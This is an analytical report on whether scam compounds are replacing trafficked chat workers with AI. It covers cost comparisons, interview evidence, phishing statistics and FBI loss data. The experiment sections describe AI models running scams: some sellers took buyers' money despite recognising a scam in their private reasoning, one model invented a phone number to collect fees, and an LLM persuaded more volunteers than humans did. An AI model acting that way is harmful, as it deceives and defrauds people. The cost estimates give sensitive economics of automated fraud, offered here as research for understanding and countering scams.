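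The 34 interviewees were not a random sample, so their agreement doesn't prove that every compound uses ChatGPT. They could describe only what they had seen before they left or spoke to the researchers, and the models at the end of 2026 are much more capable than those of early 2025.

### Why cheap labor slowed automation

Insiders gave a simple reason for keeping the workers. Trafficked labor still cost less than paying a model provider for every message.

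Checking that claim requires knowing what a compound spends on each worker. Gressel and colleagues list the main expenses as recruitment, training, food, lodging and protection from the local authorities, but give no amounts. Amerhauser and Thill's range of $300 to $700 a month covers only wages, and only where compounds pay them. Compounds also recover some of this spending by charging workers inflated prices and keeping them in debt, and one insider said he had received a bill for "breathing seaside air."

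A rough calculation suggests that the claim was plausible but depended heavily on the price of the model. If a worker costs the compound $600 a month in total and keeps 30 conversations going, each conversation costs $20 a month. A model might send 50 messages a day in each conversation, or 1,500 a month, and it has to reread its instructions and the recent conversation before each one. If that comes to 5,000 tokens (the fragments of words that providers charge for) per message, the model reads 7.5 million tokens a month. This would cost $22.50 at $3 per million tokens, slightly more than the worker, but only $2.25 at 30 cents per million.

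Workers who paste messages into an ordinary ChatGPT account avoid most of this expense, because a subscription costs the same each month however many victims they write to. This may help explain why compounds widely adopted clumsy copying and pasting while full automation stayed at the trial stage. Gressel and colleagues expect prices to keep falling and full automation to follow.

The 87% is a share of staff, not of costs, so automation would cut costs by less than 87%. The next table estimates the saving, using invented figures for a division like the one in Myanmar. It assumes that the division takes in $2 million a month, that its 39 senior staff cost $3,000 each, that rent, software and supplies cost $100,000, and that launderers take 20%.

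| Full monthly cost of one chat worker | Chat workers' share of costs, without laundering | Chat workers' share of costs, with laundering |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 38% | 17% |
| $1,500 | 64% | 39% |

Even if a chat worker costs three times the lower estimate, the labor that AI could replace makes up less than two-thirds of the costs, and less than two-fifths when the launderers' cut is included.

An established compound would save even less, at least at first. It has already paid for its dormitories and for recruiting the people in them, and it won't recover that money by switching to AI. It must also keep paying officials for as long as it occupies the site. Amerhauser and Goodwin conclude that scam centers thrive where corruption goes beyond small bribes to protection by senior politicians. A group that has arranged such protection is unlikely to give it up lightly. A new group can avoid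 all these costs by starting with software. If so, the first heavily automated romance-baiting operations are more likely to be small newcomers than converted compounds, and researchers who interview compound workers could easily miss them.

### Have compounds begun to replace their workers?

The evidence from 2026 mostly points to software that makes each worker more productive. For *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), the research group C4ADS and the Associated Press interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines about their tools. C4ADS then examined two sets of these tools, in some cases down to the source code. The sellers described the tools as aids for Chinese companies that want to sell abroad, but advertised on Telegram, took payment in cryptocurrency and offered features for hiding the user's identity.

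One tool translates chats in over 100 languages and includes a role-playing chatbot built on GPT-4. Users can give the chatbot information about an industry, which may help a worker with little schooling pose as an engineer, for example. Another tool, from a suite called 007TG, gathers a worker's conversations from 15 messaging services in one window, writes automatic replies, and keeps a file on each target so one scammer can pass a victim to the next.

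The 007TG suite also included a program that monitored staff. It took random screenshots of their computers, logged their hours and used AI models from American, French and Chinese companies to write reports on their behavior. It also tracked mood changes in the targets' replies, probably so managers could judge each worker's progress. A compound that expected to get rid of its workers soon would have little use for such a program, though the program could replace some of the supervisors.

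Di Girolamo infers much of this from what the software could do and how its makers sold it, so it is less certain how many compounds used each feature. The company behind 007TG closed in December 2025 and blamed hackers. A large marketplace for scammers stopped most of its business at about the same time, so police pressure is another possible explanation.

Eric Huber, who investigates criminal groups for TD Bank, reached a similar view from different examples. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) reports on his demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August. Huber stressed that the tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than run the scam themselves. One app combines the victim's profile with the scammer's false identity to suggest convincing replies, and can clone voices. Another tracks how far each victim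 has progressed and sets workers a daily quota of people to contact. Managers punish workers who miss the quota.

The people who sell or study these tools might still overlook operations that don't need workers. According to SC Media's *Talk to the LLM*, BeeSafe AI co-founder Ariana Mirian and her team instead had AI models pose as potential victims and followed more than 1,000 conversations with scammers, which lasted seven or eight days on average. She found little use of AI. The scammers usually used real pictures and videos that they had stolen, and "for the most part, it's still humans on the other end."

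This doesn't contradict the 34 insiders' accounts. A worker who pastes in a reply from ChatGPT is still a human on the other end, and it is hard to tell from the text alone how much of a message a model wrote. But Mirian's conversations came from many kinds of scams, including job scams and appeals for sympathy, so they make it less likely that fully automated scams were already common by mid-2026 but people who study compounds had missed them.

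Her data also allow a rough estimate of how much higher productivity would save in wages. The scammers asked for money after about 60 exchanges. If each exchange takes two minutes, a worker spends two hours on a target before finding out whether the target will pay. At $500 a month for 300 hours of work, those two hours cost $3.33 in wages. If AI drafts cut the time per exchange to one minute, the cost falls to $1.67.

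A compound can use that saving to halve its staff or to hold twice as many conversations. It will prefer more conversations as long as it can find new targets and collect their money, especially if it has already paid to recruit the workers. Cutting staff would make sense only if the extra conversations brought in little, for example because the launderers could not handle more payments. So a compound may keep all its workers for years after AI can do much of their job.

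The size of the workforce does not yet show whether AI is replacing scam workers. OHCHR's figure of at least 300,000 workers is hard to reconcile with widespread replacement, but there is no comparable count from before ChatGPT, and the total could hold steady if some compounds shrank while new ones opened elsewhere.

### What automation would mean for trafficked workers

If AI replaced the chat workers, traffickers would have less reason to capture people for this work. Researchers and police disagree about how much this would help.

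Ling Li took part in the interviews for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. In *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia's scam complexes* (Ang, 2025), Li says that AI already writes and sends the first messages in some scam centers and may eventually take over the later stages too. Li worries that foreign governments might then lose interest in fighting the centers, because fewer of their citizens would be at risk of trafficking.

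Recent events give some support to this fear. Governments have tended to pressure Thailand, Cambodia and Myanmar after a shocking case, such as the kidnapping of the Chinese actor Wang Xing in Thailand in January 2025 or the murder of a South Korean near a Cambodian compound. The pressure led to crackdowns and thousands of arrests in Cambodia and Myanmar, but a scam run by software would produce no such cases to prompt it.

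It would still take victims' savings, which gives governments a separate reason to act. The effect Li describes should therefore be strongest in countries whose affected citizens are mostly inside the compounds, and weaker in countries such as the United States, where far more people lose money to the compounds than end up in them. But the first group includes some of the compounds' closest neighbors, which may have the most influence over them.

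Stephanie Baroud, an analyst at Interpol, doubts that trafficking would fall much. Criminal groups have spent years building networks to recruit and move people, and Ang reports that Baroud expects them to use these networks for other purposes. "We cannot really say that AI will end trafficking," she said. Whether she is right depends on how much other forced work is available and how much traffickers can earn from it. If they earn less than they did from scamming, they will probably capture fewer people, though they may not release those they already hold.

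Crackdowns could also speed up the shift from human labor to AI. Each raid makes it riskier and more expensive to keep hundreds of people in one place but doesn't affect the price of an AI model. Gressel and colleagues expect that enforcement will make forced labor less workable and that using models may become the only way to keep running scams on a large scale. Governments would then help free captives but also push scams into a form that is harder to find.

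AI has probably made conditions worse so far for people still in the compounds. Workers already faced violence for missing their quotas. If AI lets a worker write to twice as many people, managers can double the quota, and monitoring software makes it easier to catch anyone who slows down or tries to warn a victim. Translation tools may also let recruiters traffic a wider range of people, since workers no longer need to speak the scam victims' language. None of the interviews measured these effects, but they follow from what the tools do.

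Li also expects investigators to find fewer informants. Escaped and rescued workers have supplied much of what outsiders know about scam compounds, including the floor plans that let Gressel and colleagues map the division in Myanmar. A few well-paid staff who chose the job would have much less reason to talk.

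## Experiments that put AI in the worker's place

Experiments can test how a scam would fare without its workers by giving an AI model the worker's job and counting how many people do what it asks. Interviews with scam workers show only which AI tools they use. Researchers can't take a victim's savings, so every experiment replaces some part of the fraud with something harmless. A volunteer may install an app instead of sending money, or a second AI model may play the victim. How far the results apply to real fraud depends largely on what the researchers replaced.

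### A week of chat with a person and an AI

Gressel and colleagues tested the trust-building stage of romance-baiting. They told 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would text with two people for a week for a study of online relationships. One of the two was actually an LLM. Volunteers had to text each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. Both partners followed a seven-day plan drawn from scammers' playbooks but kept the chat platonic, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

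The LLM persuaded 46% of the volunteers, compared with 18% for the human partners. Volunteers also reported more trust in the LLM on a questionnaire and sent it 70 to 80% of all their messages. One described its company as "almost addictive." Some wondered during the week whether it was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly guessed which one, so there were apparently clues that most had overlooked until then.

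Of the 22 volunteers, ten installed the LLM's app and four installed the human partner's. Each volunteer met both partners, so the strength of this evidence depends on how much the two groups overlap. If all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the LLM's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If one of the four installed only the human partner's app, the figure is 7%, above the 5% that researchers usually accept. The trust scores are stronger evidence, since a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Another ten people began the trial but dropped out, for reasons the researchers consider unrelated to it.

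The human partners also recommended a puzzle app, while the LLM recommended a productivity app. Two days earlier, the LLM had mentioned that it was helping a friend improve that app. Some volunteers may have found the productivity app more useful, or wanted to do the LLM a favor. The researchers could have measured this effect by having each partner recommend each app to half of the volunteers.

The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and a desperate need to succeed, so they might have persuaded more than 18%. But a compound worker has dozens of other chats to keep up, which leaves less attention for each target. Attention may have been much of the LLM's appeal, since volunteers praised it as a good listener.

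The trial can't supply a conversion rate for a real scam, because installing a free app is a much smaller step than investing one's savings, and the volunteers had agreed to keep chatting, whereas many real targets stop replying. It is more useful for estimating *q*, the number of people an AI converts for each one that a human worker would. Taken at face value, the LLM's *q* was about 2.5. If experienced scammers had persuaded 80% of the volunteers, it would still have been almost 0.6. In the earlier example with a labor share of 0.9, an AI needed a *q* of only 0.11 to match the worker's cost per payer, so the LLM could have done much worse and still have been worth using. The trial also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now well out of date.

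### A marketplace scam with no people in it

In Squire's simulated furniture scam, published in November 2026, each of the ten models played the seller in 120 conversations and also played the buyer. The seller's instructions did not contain the word "scam." All the buyers wanted the furniture and were willing to pay for delivery, but the four types of buyer needed different amounts of reassurance.

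| Buyer | What the buyer needs before paying | Share who paid in advance, if the seller played along |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Somewhere to send the money | 89% |
| Progressive | A delivery date and terms that don't change | 87% |
| Cautious | Something that lowers the risk, such as paying half on delivery | 92% |
| Guarded | Signs of a real, findable person, such as a full name or phone number | 21% |

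The buyer paid at least part of the fee in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third exchange. Cautious buyers were as easy to cheat as credulous ones because the seller could offer to take $35 immediately and $35 on delivery. The first $35 was still a profit for the seller because the furniture didn't exist.

The models differed widely in what they would do. xAI's Grok refused all 120 times. Meta's Muse dropped the role and warned the buyer in 55 conversations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 seldom refused outright, but in 88 conversations it kept playing the seller and agreed to take no money until delivery. Squire calls this a concession and notes that it protects the buyer just as well as a refusal. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro took money from most of the easier buyers but made the same concession to the guarded buyer in 59 of 60 conversations.

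Other models persuaded the guarded buyer to pay by lying. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, invented a phone number in 16 of these conversations and collected the fee in all 16. The sellers recognized a possible scam in 472 conversations, usually in their private reasoning, but still took the money in 133 of them. In one case, Sonnet reasoned, "I do intend to deliver," although it had nothing to deliver.

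A scammer can choose the most compliant model, so the average across all ten understates the risk. The compliant models were also among the cheapest. DeepSeek's model and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, got paid in 85 to 87% of conversations, at less than half a cent in model fees per payment. Opus cost about 13 cents per payment because it rarely took the money.

The buyers are the main weakness of the experiment. Their instructions told them what would persuade them and that they were in a simulation, which may have made them more cooperative. Because one model played both sides, a high payment rate could mean a skilled seller or a gullible buyer. Some sellers also suspected a test, which may have made them behave better than they would in a real scam. The 61% therefore measures the models' willingness to run the scam, as Squire intended, but doesn't show how many real people would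 pay.

The cost figures are more informative, because the scam could succeed far less often and still cover its costs. GLM-5.3 cost about 0.4 cents per conversation, including the buyer's side. Suppose the seller also needs Facebook accounts at about 9 cents each, close to the price Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found, and each account lasts for ten conversations. One $70 payment would then cover more than 5,000 conversations, compared with about 200 if a worker earning $2 an hour spent ten minutes on each buyer. The AI seller would spend about twice as much on accounts as on the model. The number of buyers who answer the listings would probably limit such a scam long before model fees did.

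### Why another study found little help for fraudsters

Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion nine months before Squire, in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how much 14 models would help a person carry out romance scams, identity theft and scams that impersonate a chief executive. With advice from police and policy experts, they wrote sequences of 12 requests that followed each fraud from planning to expansion. Another AI model graded the replies.

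Across 20,088 evaluations, 88.5% of the replies were refusals or too general to use. Only 5.6% contained material a fraudster could use immediately. On a separate scale for information, 67.5% contained nothing beyond what experts thought a basic web search would find.

Mai and colleagues asked for advice that a person would then have to carry out, whereas Squire had the model do the talking itself. Advice mostly lowers the fixed cost of learning to run a scam, while conversation is a marginal cost. Compounds already have playbooks and newcomers can buy scripts, so they lose little when a model refuses to plan a fraud. They spend far more on the hours of chat, and most of the messages in a chat look harmless on their own.

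Wording also explains part of the difference. Mai and colleagues worded each request in two ways, one openly criminal and one with an innocent explanation. The innocent version raised the average score for practical usefulness by 0.86 points on a six-point scale. Squire's instructions, which described a sale with a delivery fee, were closer to the innocent version. But most models' replies to the innocent requests still scored low in Mai's study.

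Safety training seems to account for many of those scores. Two small open models that other developers had altered to remove this training gave usable material in 22.5% of their replies, about four times the overall rate. The models in the study were also older than Squire's, and Mai and colleagues tried only simple ways around their safeguards. They fixed all the requests in advance, whereas a real fraudster would adapt to the replies. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that someone who simply asked these models for help with a fraud usually got little of use. It doesn't measure how much labor a model could save someone who already knows how to run a fraud.

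### Earlier tests with emails and phone calls

The best-known cost estimates come from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers they had recruited around universities, who expected targeted marketing emails. They divided the volunteers into four groups of about 25 and counted how many in each group clicked the link.

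| Email | Clicked the link | Assumed human time per email | Estimated profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% | 15 minutes | −$4.00 |
| Written by a human expert | 54% | 30 minutes | −$2.00 |
| AI research and writing, with human edits | 56% | 4.4 minutes | $36.50 |
| AI research and writing | 54% | 1 minute | $94.80 |

The AI looked up each recipient online and wrote a personal email for about 4 cents. The researchers did the same work by hand for four people and took an average of 34 minutes per recipient.

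The model behind the profit column calculates expected takings per email by multiplying the click rate, the share of clicks that lead to money, and $136 per successful attack. It then subtracts running costs and the value of the phisher's time. The table uses the researchers' middle assumption that 2.35% of clicks lead to money, and values the phisher's time at an average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. Under these assumptions, an email written by AI brings in about $1.72. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the system takes 260 hours of a programmer's time, or $16,120, which the phisher would recover after emailing about 10,200 people.

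That estimate depends heavily on the 2.35% rate, which comes from legitimate marketing because the researchers found no credible figure for crime. In the pharmacy spam that Kanich and colleagues measured, only about 0.27% of visits led to an attempted purchase. That rate may not apply to password theft, but if it did, the phisher would have to email about 300,000 people to recover the cost of the system. The model also leaves out the work of turning a click into money.

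The comparison is less fair to the human expert than it looks. Everyone in the expert's group received the same email, so 30 minutes of work covered 25 people, or 1.2 minutes each. At that rate, the expert makes about $81 an hour, not far below the AI's $95. Heiding and colleagues reasonably expect that one email would work less well on a larger, more varied group. The AI's advantage would then be that it can write to people who have nothing in common without spending half an hour on each.

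A larger trial supports that interpretation. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) tested emails on about 7,700 people. Personalized emails from an LLM got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, whether a person or an LLM had written the generic email. The improvement therefore came from the personal details, not the quality of the writing. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested emails written by people and by LLMs on roughly 9,000 university employees. The emails seemed to come from inside the university, and the LLM's did at least as well as those written by people.

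The 54% click rate is a poor guide to other settings. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 people clicked, which is 11% of the people and about 4.5% of the emails. These emails came from templates, without research on each recipient. At a 4.5% click rate, the earlier model's expected takings fall from $1.72 per email to 14 cents. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) also reports the 54% figure, but it is the journal version of the 2024 study, with the same 101 volunteers, so it adds no independent evidence.

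Phone scams are harder to automate because the caller has to react at once. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) built agents that could speak and use a web browser during a phone call. They tried five scams five times each, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. The successful calls cost less than 75 cents on average, ranging from 12 cents for stealing cryptocurrency to $2.51 for a bank transfer.

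Those prices leave out the calls that failed. The bank transfer worked only once in five attempts, so if the failed calls cost as much as the successful one, each success cost about $12.55. Many failures in the other scams came from misheard passwords and usernames, a problem that better speech recognition should reduce. More fundamentally, the agents never had to persuade anyone, because a researcher played a trusting victim.

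*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested persuasion by having an AI caller phone 240 people who were playing employees of an invented company. The caller got sensitive information from 52% of them, at a cost of 50 cents to $1.16 per success. The rate was 77% among people who had not been warned about such calls and 33% among those given the strongest warning. However, the information was also invented, so participants lost nothing by revealing it.

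In 2024, AI calls weren't clearly cheaper than human ones. At $2 an hour, a worker's time on a three-minute call costs 10 cents. Even if only one call in five succeeded, each success would cost 50 cents, about the lowest price that Figueiredo and colleagues reported for the AI.

### What a three-week chat costs

None of these experiments measured the cost of the weeks of conversation that romance-baiting requires, but their data can be used to estimate it. In Gressel and colleagues' trial, the partners were told to write messages of 10 to 30 words. For another test, the researchers generated sample romance-baiting chats with 30 to 50 turns a day. The scammer would send 15 to 25 messages a day if each message counts as a turn, or up to 50 if a turn is a message and its reply.

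Three weeks of chat, at 25 messages a day and 20 words each, comes to 10,500 words, or about 14,000 tokens. Rereading the conversation before each reply takes far more tokens. At 5,000 per message, as in the earlier estimate, the total is about 2.6 million.

Squire's records give an idea of current prices. If each of those conversations had seven messages and the model handled 1,000 tokens per message, the fees work out to about 10 cents per million tokens for DeepSeek's model, 50 cents for GLM-5.3 and $6 for GPT-6.1 Sol Pro. These rates combine reading and writing, and writing costs more per token than reading. A long chat is mostly reading, so the estimates below are more likely to be too high than too low.

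| Three-week chat | Total tokens | At 10 cents per million | At 50 cents per million | At $6 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light: 15 messages a day, 2,000 tokens each | 0.6 million | $0.06 | $0.32 | $3.78 |
| Medium: 25 messages a day, 5,000 tokens each | 2.6 million | $0.26 | $1.31 | $15.75 |
| Heavy: 50 messages a day, 10,000 tokens each | 10.5 million | $1.05 | $5.25 | $63.00 |

In the next table, the middle case for the worker is the earlier example of $600 a month and 30 chats. The other two cases are a cheaper one and a more expensive one. The table counts three weeks as 0.7 months.

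| Worker | Full monthly cost | Chats at once | Cost per three-week chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | $300 | 50 | $4.20 |
| Middle | $600 | 30 | $14.00 |
| High cost | $1,500 | 20 | $52.50 |

In the middle case, the worker costs $14 per chat, more than ten times the $1.31 for GLM-5.3. A model would have to cost over $5.33 per million tokens to be more expensive than the worker, and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro is, narrowly. A low-cost worker is also cheaper than GLM-5.3 for heavy chats, but not for light or medium ones.

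The insiders told Gressel and colleagues in late 2024 and 2025 that trafficked labor was cheaper than AI. At the $3 per million tokens used in the earlier estimate, a medium chat costs $7.88, so their claim was true for low-cost workers and doubtful for the rest. At late-2026 prices, model fees alone no longer support the claim in most cases.

The compound managers' rule against Chinese models still leaves cheap options. Squire also tested Nemotron, from the American company Nvidia, and its fees work out to about 32 cents per million tokens. Chinese open models can also run on other companies' computers, as DeepSeek's did in Squire's experiment.

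Besides model fees, automation requires paying someone to run the system. A technician who costs $3,000 a month would add $2,100 over three weeks. Spread over 1,000 chats, that is $2.10 each, which raises the total for a medium chat with GLM-5.3 to $3.41. With only 100 chats, the technician adds $21 to each, and AI becomes more expensive than the middle worker. The two cost the same at about 165 chats, or the work of five or six people. An operator who can run the system without hiring anyone would break even with far fewer.

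A cheap model might also be a worse scammer. If contact data and accounts cost 50 cents per target, as in the earlier example, a medium chat costs $3.91 with GLM-5.3 at a scale of 1,000 chats and $14.50 with the middle worker. To match the worker's cost per person won over, the model would need to win over at least 27% as many people. The seven-day trial suggests an LLM can do better than that, but the trial was a third as long as a medium chat and used more expensive models. In Squire's study the cheap models did well, but only in conversations of a few messages. Nobody has published a test of a cheap model over several weeks with people who didn't know it was an AI.

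Whether AI is cheaper also depends on whether the operation already has workers. AI is cheaper for a new operation at any substantial scale, but an established compound has already paid to recruit its workers. If another month of food and guarding costs $150 per person, and each person handles 50 chats at a time, a three-week chat costs the compound $2.10. That is less than the $3.41 for the automated version, so the insiders' claim would still be true for this compound.

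## What traffic measurements and loss statistics show so far

If AI can now hold a scam conversation for less than most paid workers cost, the amount of fraud should eventually rise. Testing this requires separate measures of attempts, successful frauds, money lost, and the share of fraud made with AI. A spammer who replaces a million human-written emails with a million from an LLM raises only the AI share. If a scammer contacts twice as many people but persuades half as large a share of them, attempts double while the number of victims stays the same.

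### How much spam AI writes

The most careful measurement comes from researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, an email security company. They analyzed hundreds of thousands of unwanted emails that Barracuda had caught since February 2022. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025, LLMs generated 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise (BEC) emails, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money.

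Emails don't come with labels showing whether a person or an AI wrote them, so the researchers used ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a dividing line. They assumed that people had written nearly all earlier emails, and counted how often their detectors wrongly flagged those emails as AI-written. They also tested the detectors on emails they had generated themselves.

Suppose a detector flags 1% of the old emails, 80% of the researchers' own AI emails and 41% of this month's spam. The true AI share of this month's spam is then about 51%. But spammers may use different models or instructions, and if the detector catches only 60% of their AI emails, the true share is about 68%. The researchers took their own figures from the most precise of three detectors and call them conservative, which is reasonable as long as false alarms stay rare.

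False alarms could have become more common since 2022 if people have picked up the style of chatbots. The detectors also can't measure how much of the work the AI did. They may put an email that a person wrote and an LLM corrected for grammar in the same category as one the LLM wrote entirely.

AI seems mostly to have improved the writing. The AI-generated emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than the human ones, but Barracuda found that they conveyed about as much urgency. Some AI-generated emails were reworded copies of one another, probably so that spammers could test which version got past filters and drew clicks. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) quotes the study's lead author, Wei Hao, as saying that attackers mainly use AI to improve quality "rather than altering attack strategies."

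This saves very little labor, since a spammer can send one text to a million people.

According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the AI share rose steadily until early 2024, jumped in March of that year and has fluctuated since July. The jump could mean that a few large spammers, or the makers of a popular tool, switched to AI at about the same time. Because the 51% is a share of emails, one big sender can change it considerably.

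*Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026) shows a later and even sharper jump. It examined phishing emails that had passed through company filters and that employees then reported to Hoxhunt, a security training company. Signs of AI appeared in 4% of the emails in November 2025, 56% in December and 40% in January 2026. Most of the signs were in the design and underlying code, such as tidy section labels, emojis and boxes with rounded corners.

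These signs are less reliable than Barracuda's detectors. Luke Wescott, who writes for the email security company Sublime, points out that many of them also appear in legitimate marketing emails and that attackers can drop them within weeks. The November sample was also smaller than the other two, though 4% was in line with earlier months.

AI-written phishing is also much less personal than it could be. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* compared real phishing emails with test emails that LLMs wrote using the targets' social media posts. Only 8.6% of the real emails met the paper's standard for personalization, against 75 to 92% of the test emails. Baker and Cartier found that attackers try to insert personal details automatically but often leave the placeholder text visible, and that these mistakes did not become rarer during 2025.

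This is surprising, because *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that personalization almost tripled clicks at minimal cost. Attackers may be slow to replace tools that work. Or something other than clicks may limit their income, in which case tripling clicks would add little to it.

### More spam, or the same spam with a new author?

If LLMs write half of all spam and people still write as much as before, total spam must have doubled. The available counts show no increase close to that size.

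The longest series comes from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that collects reports from companies and the public. APWG counts each phishing site as one attack, no matter how many emails lead to it. Digital Transactions' *No Slowdown for Record-Breaking Phishing Attacks* gives APWG's total for the third quarter of 2022, the last full quarter before ChatGPT, as 1,270,883. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 1,069,681 for the second quarter of 2026, which is 16% lower. The annual total was almost flat between 2024 and 2025, at 3.76 million and 3.8 million attacks (APWG, 2026).

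The same calculation works for Hoxhunt's winter surge, when the share of AI-assisted emails rose from 4% to between 40 and 56%. If these emails had come on top of the old ones, there would have been 1.6 to 2.2 times as much phishing in total. APWG's count fell by 4% in the last quarter of 2025 and rose by 14% in the first quarter of 2026. This suggests that AI mostly replaced older phishing templates, although APWG's count is of sites, not emails, and one site can receive visitors from many more emails than before.

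Other counts rose by very different amounts. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* recorded 5% more phishing reports in August to October 2025 than in the previous three months. The security company Kaspersky (2026) said its users encountered over 144 million malicious or unwanted email attachments in 2025, up 15%. The European's *AI-driven phishing surges 204%* repeats a claim from Cofense, another security company, that phishing campaigns carrying malware tripled in 2025.

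| What was counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites (APWG) | Third quarter of 2022 to second quarter of 2026 | −16% |
| Phishing sites (APWG) | 2024 to 2025 | +1% |
| Phishing reports (Cybercrime Information Center) | May–July to August–October 2025 | +5% |
| Malicious or unwanted attachments (Kaspersky) | 2024 to 2025 | +15% |
| Malware-carrying phishing campaigns (The European, from Cofense) | 2024 to 2025 | +204% |

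Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each company counts. Cofense says it stopped a malicious email every 19 seconds, or about 1.7 million a year, far fewer than Kaspersky's 144 million. Cofense also found that 76% of the links in its malware emails were unique. If AI makes every copy of an email look new, a company that counts distinct campaigns may report a surge even if the number of emails stays the same.

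Even APWG's count depends on how many people send in reports. Its count of distinct subject lines in reported phishing emails fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 two quarters later, then rose to 83,951. APWG notes that some email systems treat phishing emails as harmful and block users from forwarding them to it.

The theory predicts flat totals for bulk email, but this is a weak test because totals would also be flat if AI had no effect on fraud. The stronger prediction is that fraud needing human conversation will grow, and counts of phishing sites miss most of that fraud.

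Fraud by phone and text message has grown faster. Crane Authentication, an APWG member, found that text-message phishing rose by 40% and voice-call phishing by 20% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. In APWG's report for late 2025, the company described steady growth of 30 to 40% per quarter in text-message fraud. At that pace, the volume would roughly triple or quadruple in a year.

Crane's own explanation is that text messages avoid email filters, which would be a good reason to use them even without AI. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), which studied scam texts that people had posted on Reddit, notes that ready-made phishing kits also became easier to get over the same period. The study could not identify which messages an LLM had written or measure how much LLMs had contributed.

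BEC attempts that asked for a wire transfer rose even more, by 88% in one quarter, according to the security company Fortra's figures in the APWG report. Much of the rise came from one gang, which Fortra calls Scripted Sparrow. The gang sends fake invoices for executive coaching and an invented email exchange between the coaching firm and the company's boss. An LLM could easily write the invoices and emails. But the gang also controls a vast network of mule accounts, mostly at American banks, and few rivals can build such a network by paying for a model.

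### What victims report losing

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints that people file with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. Reported losses were $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024.

Losses were growing quickly before scammers had LLMs. They rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, and by 21 to 33% in each of the three years since. If cheaper conversation is adding to the losses, its effect is too small to show in the total.

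The breakdown by type of crime is more useful, because it separates crimes that need long conversations from those that don't.

| Type of crime | Change in complaints, 2024–2025 | Change in losses, 2024–2025 | Average loss per complaint, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government impersonation | +87% | +97% | $24,600 |
| Investment | +52% | +32% | $118,500 |
| Technical support | +33% | +46% | $44,700 |
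| Romance | +29% | +38% | $40,100 |
| Business email compromise | +16% | +10% | $123,000 |
| Non-payment or non-delivery | +14% | −36% | $8,900 |
| Phishing | −1% | +208% | $1,100 |

Complaints grew most for the four crimes in which a scammer usually has to talk to the victim at length, and did not grow for phishing. Cheaper conversation would produce this pattern. The pattern is recent, since between 2023 and 2024 complaints about romance scams hardly changed and those about technical support scams fell slightly.

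However, complaints about credit card and check fraud also rose by 46% in 2025, and complaints about harassment and stalking rose by 85%. Cheaper scam conversations can't explain either increase. Something else must have raised complaints across many types of crime, and it may account for part of the increase in scams too.

If scammers have begun to pursue poorer targets, the average loss should fall. In 2025 it fell by 14% for investment fraud but rose for the other three conversation-heavy crimes. The average for all complaints rose from about $5,300 in 2020 to $20,699 in 2025, which suggests that scams have become better organized and large sums easier to send.

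Complaints are a poor measure of small losses, however, because someone who loses $70 on a sofa that doesn't exist may never tell the FBI. The data is therefore likely to miss scams that use long conversations to steal small sums, which would be the clearest sign that conversation has become cheaper for scammers.

### The part the FBI links to AI

The FBI began tagging complaints as AI-related in 2025, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. That year it tagged 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses.

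| Type of crime | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from that crime |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing | $10.3 million | 4.8% |

The tag means only that the complaint mentions AI, so a victim who chatted with an LLM for weeks without suspecting it would file an untagged complaint. The FBI takes the gap between AI-related and total investment losses as a sign that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved.

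The BEC figures give an idea of how much the tag misses. Barracuda's detectors attributed 14% of BEC emails to AI in April 2025, while the FBI tagged 135 of its 24,768 BEC complaints for the year, or about 0.5%. The samples differ, since Barracuda counted emails it caught and the FBI counted incidents people reported. But it would be odd if AI-written emails were so much less likely to succeed that this explained the gap.

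Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025. Insiders described daily use of ChatGPT to Gressel and colleagues, and if that is typical of these scams, AI had some part in most of those losses.

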